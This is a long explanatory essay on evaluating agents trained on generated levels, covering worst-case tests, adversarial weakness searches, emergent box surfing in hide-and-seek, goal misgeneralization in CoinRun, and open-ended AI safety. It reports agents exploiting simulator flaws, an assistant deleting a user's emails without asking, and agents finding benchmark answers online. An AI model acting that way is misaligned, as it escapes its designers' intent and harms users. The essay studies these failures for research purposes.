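Real plots often show neither smooth progress nor regular bands. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) counted eight plots with smooth progress among 22 published ones, four that were nearly uniform, and ten with an irregular patchwork that they call tartan. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken tartan plots as evidence of cycling.

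To find out whether that was justified, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved players for Rock–Paper–Scissors, a game in which no pure strategy can stay ahead for long. They evolved two populations of 20 players against each other for 256 generations, encoding each player as three probabilities, one for each move. With this encoding, play cycled about every 40 generations, and bands appeared in the plot once the researchers had blurred out the small details. In further studies, irregular cycles produced tartan, but so did random drift. A tartan plot therefore can't show whether a population keeps rediscovering old strategies or is drifting at random.

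Some researchers recommend recording behaviour as well as scores. For Rock–Paper–Scissors, they marked every generation in which one population's best player chose Paper, or the other's chose Rock, with probability above 0.66. A similar log for a maze could record how often the student follows a wall or turns back from a dead end.

A generator can make a student learn and forget the same skills repeatedly, even though the levels it chooses don't adapt to the student as an evolved opponent does. In the apple-and-banana game, Robust PLR's curriculum swung back and forth between apple and banana phases. A student saved during an apple phase would do badly on levels saved during a banana phase, however long it had trained.

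Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is against old ones, and global progress is against new ones that the agent has not met. They wrote that competitive coevolution had not yet shown long-term global progress, and that its most common result was a cycle in which populations abandon and rediscover similar strategies. A table built from one run can show historical progress, but testing for global progress requires levels from another source, because every level in the table comes from the same generator. One option is to run the generator again from a different random seed and test each run's student on the other run's levels, though this requires a second training run.

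### How many tests are enough?

Cross-evaluation doesn't determine which levels to save. De Jong and Pollack addressed a more general form of this question in "Ideal Evaluation from Coevolution" (2004). De Jong explains in *The challenge of accurate evaluation* that, for any given group of learners, a test set of limited size can give exactly the same evaluation as the full set of possible tests.

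Measuring progress on changing tasks depends on how we compare learners. Suppose student A solves corridor mazes but fails switchbacks, and student B does the reverse. If we average their scores, the student who can solve the more common type of maze in the test wins. De Jong and Pollack instead treat each test as a separate objective. A counts as better than B only if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. By this standard neither student is better, and adding fifty more corridor mazes would not change that.

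A limited set of tests is enough to compare every pair of learners. To compare A with B, we need to know whether A does better than B on any test, and whether B does better than A on any test. A single test is enough to show that one learner does better somewhere. Among n learners there are n(n − 1) such questions, so at most n(n − 1) well-chosen tests preserve every comparison. For 20 learners, that is at most 380 mazes, out of more than 10⁴⁷ possible levels.

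The result also shows one way a test set goes stale. The 380 mazes are sufficient only for those 20 students. A 21st student might differ from the others only in being able to solve switchbacks, and if none of the 380 is a switchback maze, the test will miss the difference. Each new student can therefore require new tests, even if the old set was perfect for the original 20.

Finding the right tests is also hard when useful mazes are extremely rare, and luck can make equally skilled students look different. Suppose two identical students each solve every maze 90% of the time, and each gets one attempt at 20 mazes. There is a 72% chance that each will beat the other on at least one maze, so a test-by-test comparison would show a difference in skill where none exists. Averaging can hide real differences, but it is much less sensitive to this noise. Researchers who compare students test by test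 need many attempts per maze.

A related method builds the test set during the run. De Jong, in *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*, describes an archive of learners and tests that can accept any detected improvement and never gets worse. The learners and tests can be different kinds of thing, as students and levels are. He presents the method as an answer to earlier ones whose guarantees covered only limited cases, or whose strict entry conditions could halt progress. But this guarantee doesn't cover a student that continues to train, because its network can still lose skills that an archived copy has.

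### Counting courses that were new and then solved

Wang and colleagues credit de Jong and Pollack with the idea behind PATA-EC, the novelty measure in *Enhanced POET*. The same paper's running count of new courses, mentioned earlier, is called ANNECS (accumulated number of novel environments created and solved). A course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

1. When POET creates it, the course is neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far in the run, including retired ones.
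2. A walker later solves it.

If the existing walkers could already handle every new course, the system would not be creating real challenges. Requiring a solution prevents a generator from getting credit for impossible courses.

Including the retired walkers makes the count stricter than POET's ordinary filter, which uses only the current population. Suppose the current walkers struggle with a wide gap that a retired walker crossed easily 10,000 iterations ago. A course with that gap could pass the filter, but it would not add to ANNECS. This helps prevent a run from raising its count by returning to challenges it has already dealt with.

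Wang and colleagues ran each version of POET five times. The two versions' counts rose about equally fast at first, but the original's levelled off after around 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising almost in a straight line at the end of its 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. They attribute the original's plateau to its limited terrain encoding. This is plausible, but Enhanced POET also had a different novelty measure and a stricter transfer rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding.

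The count alone doesn't show why growth slows. The level space may have run out of new courses that walkers can solve, or walkers may need longer to master each one. Wang and colleagues say that longer training caused the slowdown in Enhanced POET, but they don't publish the data behind that explanation.

ANNECS also gives every qualifying course the same weight, whether it requires a valuable new skill or only presents an odd rhythm of bumps with no practical use. A run that reaches a difficult course in many small steps can also score higher than one that takes a few large steps, provided each step is hard enough to pass the filter. A count of 200 in one run therefore doesn't represent twice as much progress as a count of 100 in another, especially if their filters or walkers differ.

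Most importantly, ANNECS never falls, even if every current walker loses the ability to cross a gap. It measures what the whole system has created and solved at some point in the run, so finding out what any one agent can do now requires a separate test.

### Testing each student on its own worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues developed a test for individual students alongside Sampling for Learnability (SFL). Besides objecting that hand-designed levels are arbitrary, they argue that such levels don't test a central claim of unsupervised environment design, which is that its students can cope with the worst solvable levels. Their protocol looks for those levels separately for each student:

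1. Draw 10,000 random levels, keeping only solvable ones.
2. Run the student ten times on each.
3. Select the α% of levels where it had the lowest success rate.
4. Run the student again on those levels and report the average success rate from the new attempts.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) of success is the average success rate on the worst α% of levels. The name comes from finance, where CVaR is the average loss in the worst α% of cases. With 10,000 levels, α = 100% gives the average over all of them, and α = 1% gives the average over the worst 100.

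The repeat attempts correct for levels being selected because the student was unlucky on them. Suppose a student has a 90% chance of success on each of the 10,000 levels. In ten attempts at each, it will fail four or more times on about 128 of them by chance. Its worst 100 levels would have an average success rate of about 58% in those attempts. New attempts at the same levels would bring the average back to 90%, its true success rate.

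A smaller error remains in the other direction. Some levels are selected only because the student was unlucky on them, and they take the place of harder levels where it was lucky. On average, the reported figure will therefore be somewhat higher than the student's success rate on its true worst levels. More attempts per level in the initial round would reduce this error.

The protocol exposes the weakness of the invented student from earlier, which fails every switchback maze and solves everything else. If switchbacks make up 0.1% of the random levels, about ten of them will appear among the 10,000. The student's average solve rate is then 99.9%, but it falls to about 90% on its worst 1% of levels and to about zero on its worst 0.1%.

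This protocol produced the earlier result that SFL leads on the hardest levels in single-robot JaxNav and the small maze. A ranking based only on averages would largely have hidden that lead.

Each student is scored on its own worst levels, so different students are scored on different levels. A student's low score could come from levels that a rival also finds hard, or from levels that the rival solves easily. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also compare methods on the same levels. For two methods, they count how many of the 10,000 levels fall into each combination of success rates, such as 90% for one and 40% for the other. Most levels were easy for both methods, but among the rest, SFL had the higher success rate on more levels than its rivals did.

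The levels are new to the student, but a fixed procedure draws them. If that procedure almost never produces a certain kind of maze, the worst 1% of levels won't show how well the student handles it. Rutherford and colleagues also ran the test with fewer obstacles. They allowed at most 30 walls in the small maze instead of 60, and halved the maximum share of each JaxNav map that obstacles could fill. SFL remained well ahead in JaxNav, where even a sparse map can be hard to steer through, but in the small maze the methods performed almost the same. The worst-case score depends on which levels the procedure tends to draw, so results from two different procedures aren't comparable.

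The protocol also requires checking that each level is solvable. For a single agent in a maze, a route-finding program is enough. For some of the tests with four robots, Rutherford and colleagues checked that each robot individually had a route to its goal. This doesn't guarantee that all four can reach their goals together, since two robots might have to pass each other in a corridor only wide enough for one. In environments where nobody can check solvability, impossible levels would fill the worst 1% and every student would score close to zero.

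### Searching for situations that an agent handles badly

Most randomly sampled levels are wasted because the agent solves them. A search program can instead start from a level where the agent does slightly badly and alter it step by step to make the agent do worse. Samvelyan took this approach in MADRID (Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity) and applied it to TiZero, an agent that plays simulated eleven-a-side football. After 45 days of training, TiZero had beaten earlier agents by a wide margin.

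A level here is a starting position, given by the coordinates of the ball and of the 20 players other than the goalkeepers. To measure how badly TiZero handles a position, MADRID needs something to compare it with. It uses 51 reference players, of which 48 are copies of TiZero saved during its training and three are simple programs that come with the game. The estimated regret is

(reference's result against TiZero) − (TiZero's result against itself),

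with both games starting from the same position. A result is 1 for scoring a goal, −1 for conceding one and 0 for neither within 128 time steps. MADRID averages the difference over four repetitions because the game involves chance.

The search divides the pitch into 160 cells and assigns each position to the cell where the ball starts. For each cell and each reference player, it keeps the position with the highest regret found so far, up to 8,160 positions in total. At each step, it takes a stored position, shifts the players and the ball slightly at random, and estimates the regret again. It stores the new position if its cell is empty or if it has higher regret than the one already there. Dividing up the pitch stops the search from returning thousands of variants of a single mistake.

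On random positions, TiZero showed almost no weakness, and its average regret was slightly below zero because it was better than the reference players. But in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference player did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, and sometimes shot into its own goal. Samvelyan mentions a similar result in Go, where specially trained opponents won more than 97% of games against the leading program KataGo, although amateur players could easily beat those opponents.

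Building on earlier discoveries helped MADRID find more regret. Samvelyan compared it with a version that used the same archive but drew every new position at random. That version found nearly as much regret early on, then fell behind. ACCEL builds up its training levels in much the same way, but MADRID's search runs after training, and TiZero does not learn from the positions MADRID finds.

The search looks for bad positions on purpose, so the 90% figure is not a failure rate. It doesn't show how often these positions would come up in a match, or whether some would come up at all. The figure may also include some lucky results, because MADRID keeps the highest of many noisy estimates, each from only four repetitions. Rutherford and colleagues solve the same selection problem with new attempts. Replaying the stored positions many more times would give a more reliable figure.

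The reference players also limit what the search can find. If TiZero and all 51 of them make the same mistake, the estimated regret is zero, just as it is in PAIRED when the student and the antagonist both fail. Shared mistakes are plausible because 48 of the reference players are earlier versions of TiZero. Later versions revealed more serious weaknesses than earlier ones, which suggests that a stronger player from a different source might reveal more. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no serious faults.

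### An anchor set and a refreshed set

Researchers can combine several of these methods by keeping two sets of test levels. A small anchor set never changes, which allows comparison over the whole run. They replace the second, refreshed set every month with levels from the current generator, so that it follows the training distribution.

The anchor might contain 300 levels. If the student has a known job, these should be a random sample from that job. Otherwise, they could include both random and hand-designed levels. Nobody should use the anchor levels to choose settings or to decide when to stop training. At ten attempts per level, testing twelve monthly students takes 36,000 episodes. The anchor doesn't test anything its designers left out or anything too rare to appear among 300 levels. It will also stop distinguishing between students once they solve nearly all of its levels.

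For the refreshed set, the program could withhold a random 5% of the generator's new levels from training and draw 100 of them each month for testing. Testing on the training levels would reward memorization. Withholding single levels isn't enough with a method such as ACCEL, which makes new levels by editing earlier ones, because the student may still train on a level that differs from a withheld one by one piece of wall. The program would also have to withhold all levels descended from a withheld one, and preferably all levels that share an ancestor with it.

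Scores on different months' sets are not comparable, so researchers also need to run the saved students on each new set. Running twelve students on twelve sets of 100 levels, with ten attempts per level, takes 144,000 episodes a year, four times as many as the anchor requires. The refreshed set does not test anything the generator has stopped producing, so only the anchor can show whether the student has forgotten it.

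The two sets are most useful when their results conflict. The table gives invented success rates for three cases. In each case, the February and March students take the same tests.

| Case | Anchor: February student | Anchor: March student | March set: February student | March set: March student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress that the anchor misses | 98% | 98% | 35% | 60% |
| Progress on new levels, loss on old ones | 98% | 90% | 35% | 60% |
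| No visible progress | 98% | 98% | 60% | 60% |

The loss in the middle row would go unnoticed without the anchor. In the bottom row, the student may still have improved on levels that neither set contains. A worst-case test or a search like MADRID could look for such a change, but either would take many more episodes.

If the refreshed levels reveal an important skill that the anchor doesn't test, researchers may want to test it too. Replacing the anchor would break the comparison with earlier students, and adding new levels to it would change what its score means. Researchers can instead freeze one month's refreshed set as a second anchor and report its score separately. If they have saved the earlier students, they can run them all on the second anchor to compare them with later ones.

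## What behaviour can a fixed test set fail to notice?

A test score records whether the student reached the goal, but not how it got there or whether it was heading for the goal at all. During a long training run, the student may acquire an unplanned skill that nobody thought to test, as POET's walker did when it learned to stand up and jump. The student may also acquire an unintended goal, meaning only that it reliably steers towards something that coincided with the reward in training. For example, if the goal of every training maze is in the top-left corner, the student may learn to go to that corner.

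### Riding a box into the shelter

The best-known unplanned skills come from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. An agent can move, grab an object, or lock it so that the other team can't use it. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers can't move and neither team earns anything. After that, the hiders earn 1 at each time step if they are all out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earn the opposite, so no part of the reward depends on boxes or ramps.

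The arenas come from a fixed random distribution, so no generator designs them. The task still changes with the agents, because each team has to cope with whatever the other has just learned.

| Strategy | Training episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | few |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | about 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | about 100 million |
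| Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | about 110 million |
| Seekers ride boxes to the shelters | about 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | later still |

Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground. A seeker can drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, grab it and ride it across the arena, which the researchers call box surfing.

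In a variant of the game, the seekers earned points by collecting food, and the hiders lost the same number. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes.

In both cases the agents found a new way to pursue the goal they were given. A test that counted the remaining food would give the same score whether the agents built a fort around the food or a prison around the seekers.

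### What would a test from the first day have recorded?

Suppose the researchers had saved some early hiders, which only run away, and measured how often later seekers could see them. The score would have risen as the seekers learned to chase, then probably levelled off. Surfing would hardly have affected it, because a seeker doesn't need a box to catch a hider in the open. Detecting surfing would have required hiders that lock the ramps away and shut themselves in, and no hider did that for the first 100 million episodes.

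Scores against current opponents are hard to interpret too, because the opponents are also improving (the Red Queen effect). The researchers also logged how far the agents moved objects, but surfing appeared in that data as a slight increase in box movement, which doesn't show that a seeker was standing on the box.

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" mainly proposed testing agents on five separate tasks, with some further training on each. The tasks therefore measure how well earlier experience helps an agent learn, rather than zero-shot transfer. Agents from hide-and-seek did somewhat better than both agents trained from scratch and agents first trained on a reward for reaching unfamiliar states on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and moving boxes to marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents trained on that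 reward at counting boxes that had gone out of sight. At building a shelter, which hiders practise constantly, they matched the final performance of agents trained from scratch but took slightly longer to reach it.

Baker and colleagues also tested agents saved at each stage of the game. Last-stage agents did 20% better than first-stage agents at locking a box and returning. But agents saved before any tool use did about as well as later ones on the two building tasks, and they were the best at counting hidden boxes. Someone who saw only the building scores would have concluded that the agents had learned little about boxes in several hundred million games.

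The researchers suspect that the agents' skills are too entangled with hide-and-seek to carry over easily. Four of the five tasks also contain no ramps. In the fifth, surfing could at most have raised an agent's score, and the score would not have shown why. The researchers learned about surfing by watching the agents play, and they expect this to become impractical in larger environments.

### The coin at the end of the level

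An unintended goal is harder to notice, because the student may do everything right until the situation changes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and has to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

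When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different reward. Falling into a pit would be a more ordinary failure of ability. The reward was correct throughout, so the agent wasn't exploiting a badly written one.

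CoinRun generates its levels automatically, so a researcher could have tested this agent on thousands of unfamiliar levels. The agent would have done well as long as the coin was at the end of each one. The fault is in the content of the test, since every level rewards running right.

When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far, so "reach the end wall" was also the wrong description of its goal. The agent's critic, however, gave its highest values at the wall, and the visibility of a coin made no discernible difference to its predictions.

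A critic like this could also mislead a curator that scores levels by positive value loss (PVL). On a level with a moved coin, the critic would predict a high return, but the agent would run past the coin and earn nothing. PVL counts results worse than predicted as zero, so the curator could discard the levels that would correct the agent's goal.

A little variety in training can help a lot. Goal misgeneralization fell sharply when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, and that agent could find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with cheese near one corner, it kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the cheese could appear in a fairly large area.

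Sometimes the training reward is consistent with more than one goal. In another maze the reward was a yellow line, and the test offered a red line and a yellow gem. The agent usually went for the gem. This is a mistake only if the designers cared more about shape than colour, and nothing in training indicated which mattered.

### Can a regret-seeking generator correct the goal?

If the problem is that levels with a moved coin are too rare, a generator that searches for high-regret levels should find them and produce more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this idea in theory and in three small grid worlds. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is perfect for the unintended goal can do badly on the intended goal in that level.

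The paper's first theorem explains why ordinary training can fail. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy with the unintended goal loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, it can stop at this one whenever α ≤ ε. If distinguishing levels make up a share β of the levels where the policy is used, and it loses more than C on each, its average loss in use is more than βC.

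With α = 1%, β = 90% and C = 0.8, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.72 in use. Under the theorem, training can end with such a policy, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

Minimax regret rules out a large loss of this kind, because an adversary would give the student only distinguishing levels. This follows from the earlier guarantee, which covers every distribution over the level space Θ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse for students that observe the full level. Any student within ε of the best return under every such distribution must have a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum. So another training objective can give that guarantee only if it also leads to a policy with near-minimal worst-case regret.

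The experiments varied α, the share of distinguishing levels, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried none and all. The table shows roughly how common these levels had to be before domain randomization produced the intended goal.

| Grid world | Intended goal | Unintended goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | 10% |
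| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys, even surplus ones | 10% |

Regret-based methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three worlds at every share above zero, even one in 100,000. At that share, a run of Cheese in the Corner generates only about 16 distinguishing levels among 1.6 million, but ACCEL can keep these and make edited copies of them.

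Calculating exact regret, however, requires solving every level, which is easy for a mouse in a small maze and impossible in many other settings. The researchers also tried an estimate similar to MaxMC, which relies on the best return seen so far on the level. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so a student rarely gets a high return by luck, and the estimate doesn't capture the return the student could have achieved.

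A generator also can't amplify levels it never produces. With no distinguishing levels in training, ACCEL failed when its edits could move walls but not the cheese, and succeeded when they could move the cheese too. Even some of the better students failed to collect the cheese in particular places.

Learnability might do worse than regret here. A student that always runs past the cheese has a success rate of zero on those levels, so their learnability is also zero, and a method such as SFL would drop them. It might keep some of them if the student occasionally succeeded by luck. Abdel Sadek and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this.

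Their results also show that a fixed test can detect an unintended goal. In the two cheese worlds, all the methods got high returns when the cheese was in the corner or on the dish, but a fixed batch of 256 levels with the cheese elsewhere separated good students from bad ones. The researchers could build that batch only because they already suspected that students might learn to go to the corner or the dish instead of the cheese.

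### What if nobody knows which goal to suspect?

The safety argument about open-ended systems starts from this problem. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes between what the designer wants, what the system selects for, and what the resulting agents pursue. Designers usually try to write the desired outcome into the reward, but in an open-ended search they set up conditions and guess that these will lead to something useful. POET's designers, for example, wanted capable walkers, but its rules for new courses select only for novelty and suitable difficulty.

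Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction but produced humans who enjoy rich food and use birth control. They don't regard all such departures as bad, since they think much of what people value depends on them. They worry that designers can't easily choose which departures they get. Tight restrictions on a search may also prevent the discoveries that made it worth running.

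Ecoffet and colleagues cite mixed evidence. Breeders tamed foxes in about 30 generations, which suggests that people can redirect what an open-ended process has produced. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and had no effect on the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues say the evidence often doesn't allow firm conclusions, and they offer few confident recommendations.

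In one proposed experiment, researchers would run a search for a while, split it into copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies diverge. If the copies produced similar agents, a test designed from one would probably suit the others. If they diverged widely, researchers would have less reason to trust a test designed before the split.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, make a stronger claim. They argue that such systems are unpredictable by definition, because a system counts as open-ended only if some of its later products are always harder to predict from what an observer knows now. A safety check can therefore go out of date. They write the risk of a future product A, as estimated at time t, as

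R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t],

where h is the harm it does and M_t is what the observer has learned by time t. The check fails if one product has a risk of at most ε and a later one has a risk above ε.

Both risks in the formula are estimated at the same time t, so it describes an observer who could already have rated the later product as dangerous. The argument also has to cover the more worrying case, in which the observer rates a product as safe and it turns out to be harmful. Unpredictable products aren't necessarily harmful either, since a generator can produce mazes that nobody foresaw and that hurt no one. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for alignment with human values, saying that their definition of open-endedness doesn't by itself imply that alignment will fail.

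Sheth and colleagues' practical examples mostly concern language-model assistants. In one, an assistant started deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first. This is a real failure, but the reported cause was a full working memory, and it did not involve a changing training distribution. The researchers present such cases as early signs of the problem and say that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely used.

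### Will the generator expose the problem first?

Dennis and colleagues hoped that generators would expose troublesome cases before deployment. The grid-world results are the best evidence that they can. A regret-seeking generator found a handful of levels that revealed the student had learned the wrong goal, and trained the student on them until its goal changed. Nobody had to specify which wrong goal to look for.

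The hide-and-seek experiment supports both sides. Nobody predicted box surfing, which is what the safety argument would lead us to expect. But it appeared in a simulator, where it also revealed a flaw in the movement rules, and researchers would presumably much rather discover this there than on a robot.

A generator can reveal a problem only if it can produce the case where the problem occurs. In hide-and-seek with one agent on each side and no walls, only two stages of strategy appeared, so researchers using that version would never have seen surfing. ACCEL had the same limitation because it couldn't move the cheese. MADRID searches for a trained agent's weaknesses, but such a search can help only within the situations it can build.

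The reward also has to be correct in the unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it is, but note that rewards may be wrong in such cases. If they are, a generator that selects levels for high regret would train the student to do whatever the faulty reward favours, and the training curve would look like progress.

Finally, somebody has to recognize the behaviour a generator exposes. Retraining can correct an unintended goal without anyone noticing it, because the student loses reward, but an unplanned skill usually earns reward, so training strengthens it. Even if surfing had been dangerous, the seekers would have kept doing it until someone intervened.

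All the experiments on either side used toy worlds: small grids, a platform game and a simulated arena. The theorems also apply to larger worlds, but they assume that training gets close to the lowest possible worst-case regret, which current methods don't reliably achieve. For larger systems, the safety argument relies mostly on analogies with evolution and ecology, and the hope depends on the generator having the right levels and reward. I find the hope more convincing for unintended goals inside a known level space, where researchers have at least seen a mechanism work. To notice unplanned skills, researchers still have to watch what the agents do.

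## Does the same problem arise for language-model agents trained on generated tasks?

Researchers now apply the same loop to language-model agents. These agents are large language models, already trained on a huge amount of text, that carry out tasks by calling software tools, running code or operating a screen. A generator supplies tasks, the agent attempts them, and its success rate determines whether the next tasks are harder. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this difficulty-driven evolution. Much like maze researchers, they argue that fixed data can't keep pace with a model that improves.

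Tasks for language-model agents consist of text, files and code, so a generator can write a new kind of task, as the code-writing generators for reinforcement-learning agents do, instead of moving walls. Success is harder to determine than in a maze. A maze program can always detect whether the agent has reached the goal, but checking whether an agent has reformatted a report as instructed requires a verifier, a separate program or model that can be wrong.

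A language model's earlier training may also have included a public benchmark and its answers, whereas a maze student starts from random weights. An agent with web access can even find the answers during the test, as Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*.

### Longer walks through a generated city

*SimWorld Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which one language model writes code that builds 3D city scenes, and a second agent learns to walk through them to a target. In the experiment on adaptation, the generator had eight preset difficulty levels. At the lowest, the route was 4 to 8 metres long, the agent started roughly facing the target, and there were no movable obstacles. At the highest, the route was 25 to 35 metres long, the agent might start with its back to the target, and obstacles filled 35% of the walkable area.

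The agent was Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model whose weights never changed. It learned through written rules, which a language model added after reviewing the failures in each batch of 20 attempts. One such rule was to turn around first if the goal is behind. The generator moved up a level once the success rate over the last five batches reached a threshold, which fell from 80% at the lowest level to 45% at the highest.

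After 500 training episodes, this agent succeeded in 90% of attempts on SimWorld-MMNav, a separate, fixed navigation benchmark. An agent that learned its rules at a single medium level reached 72%, and an agent with no rules reached 50%. The adapting agent's training success dipped at each new level and then recovered, so its training curve alone would have been a poor guide to its progress.

With 329 test episodes, a gap of 18 points is about six standard errors, so luck on the test doesn't explain it. Luck in training might explain it, because the paper describes no repeated runs. A bigger weakness is that the agent held at one level never practised on routes longer than 18 metres, so it had less variety as well as no adaptation. The 18 points could therefore come from variety rather than from adaptation. The study also included an agent trained on randomly picked levels, a form of domain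 randomization, but the discussion of the results gives no score for that agent. In the benchmark of four-legged robots, controls like this sometimes matched the curricula.

The training distribution also changed only in ways that people had planned. The platform can generate entirely new scenes, but the adaptation varied only the route length, the starting direction and the number of obstacles.

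### A proof benchmark that hardens with its champion

In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved agents that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Every agent used the same language model, deepseek-v4-pro. Evolution changed only the code around the model, including the prompts, the tools and what the agent does when Lean rejects a proof. The starting agent made one attempt at each problem and never tried to repair a rejected proof.

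The benchmark held 76 problems from a pool of 365. The pool had three levels: simple lemmas, competition problems from the miniF2F benchmark, and university-level problems from PutnamBench. The system selects existing problems rather than writing new ones, so it is closer to Prioritized Level Replay than to POET.

If the highest-scoring agent of a generation, the champion, had solved more than 30% of the problems, the system removed up to six that every agent in the generation had solved. It replaced each one with a problem from the next level if the champion was solving at least 70% of the current level, and otherwise with another problem from the same level.

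Raw scores from different generations are not comparable, so the champion takes both the old benchmark and the new one. Its solve rates, r_t and r_{t+1}, update a difficulty coefficient:

c_{t+1} = c_t × r_t / r_{t+1}.

The system then multiplies every agent's raw score by the current coefficient, c. If the champion solves 40% of the old problems and 32% of the new ones, c rises from 1 to 1.25, and an agent that solves 36% of the new problems scores 45%. The formula treats any r_{t+1} below 0.1 as 0.1.

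This assumes that the new problems are harder for every agent by the same proportion as for the champion. As the invented runs with saved students showed, one agent's scores can't establish how hard a set of tasks is for the others. Choosing the top scorer also favours lucky agents, as it does in tuning, so the champion tends to score lower when it runs again. If its score falls from 40 to 38 this way, c rises by 5% although nothing has become harder, and ten such updates would multiply c by 1.67. Over the 15 generations, c rose from 1 to 3.17. At that value, an agent that solves 32% of the benchmark would score more than 100%.

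For the main comparison, Li, Wu and colleagues therefore used an unchanged test of 244 miniF2F problems that they had not used in the evolution. They also ran evolution once with a fixed benchmark.

| Agent | Problems solved on the unchanged test |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 12.7% |
| Fixed benchmark, two highest-scoring agents | 32.0% and 26.6% |
| Changing benchmark, generation 2 | 38.9% |
| Changing benchmark, generation 15 (best) | 45.1% |

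The agent from generation 2 weakens the case for the changing benchmark. It was already 7 points ahead of the best agent from the fixed run, even though the difficulty coefficient had only reached 1.11 and the problems had hardly changed. About half of the final 13-point lead appeared before harder problems could have contributed much, and that early lead may just reflect a lucky change to the code.

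The researchers also tested nine agents from the changing run and only two from the fixed one. If all the agents were equally good and luck moved each score by 3 points, the best of nine would still beat the best of two by almost 3 points on average. That difference is too small to explain the whole gap, but the researchers ran each version of the experiment only once, and they caution that their comparisons have no estimates of variance.

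The language model's original training data could have included miniF2F problems, since the benchmark has been public for years. The agents all use the same model, so this alone doesn't explain the differences between them. But some of the improvement could come from workflows that are better at getting the model to reproduce proofs from its training data.

### Desktop tasks rewritten in rounds

Other researchers change the benchmark to test agents that stay the same. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, started with 100 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop programs such as browsers and spreadsheets. In each of four rounds, the language model GPT-5.5 rewrote the tasks, using three agents' results on the previous versions. Each rewritten task had to keep the core of the old one and add either a harder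 demand or a software feature that the benchmark hadn't covered. It also had to leave agents some steps to spare within the 50-step limit.

To build a verifier, one agent divides the instruction into separate requirements and writes a check for each, based on data exported from the program. A second agent independently creates a finished version of the task. The two then review each other's work, which can expose missing or trivial checks.

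The table gives averages over the five agents tested. A score includes partial credit, while a full pass means the agent met every check.

| Round | Average score | Full passes | Gap in score between best and worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 77.6 | 77.6% | 21.0 |
| 1 | 60.6 | 35.8% | 8.8 |
| 2 | 59.7 | 31.8% | 11.5 |
| 3 | 54.0 | 23.0% | 7.3 |
| 4 | 47.5 | 16.4% | 9.6 |

The rewritten tasks became harder, even for agents whose results had not shaped them. From round 1 to round 4, the three agents whose results had shaped the tasks lost 13.4 points on average, and the other two lost 12.7. The large drop between the original tasks and round 1 is harder to interpret because the verifiers also changed from OSWorld's own to new ones. On tasks in the email program Thunderbird, every agent fell from at least 85 points to at most 41 in that step. The new verifiers can only partly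 check Thunderbird's state, so some of the drop could come from them.

Scores from rounds 1 to 4 are comparable for these five agents because each agent took every round and every task has a known ancestor. A new agent's score on round 4 alone would not be comparable with an older agent's score on round 1. The new agent would also have to take round 1, which would then serve as an anchor set.

The original tasks had not gone stale for ranking these five agents. Harder tasks did not separate them better overall, and the gap between the best and the worst fell by more than half. Only Seed-2.1-Pro and Qwen-3.7-Plus swapped places in the ranking, and they were 1.5 points apart in round 4.

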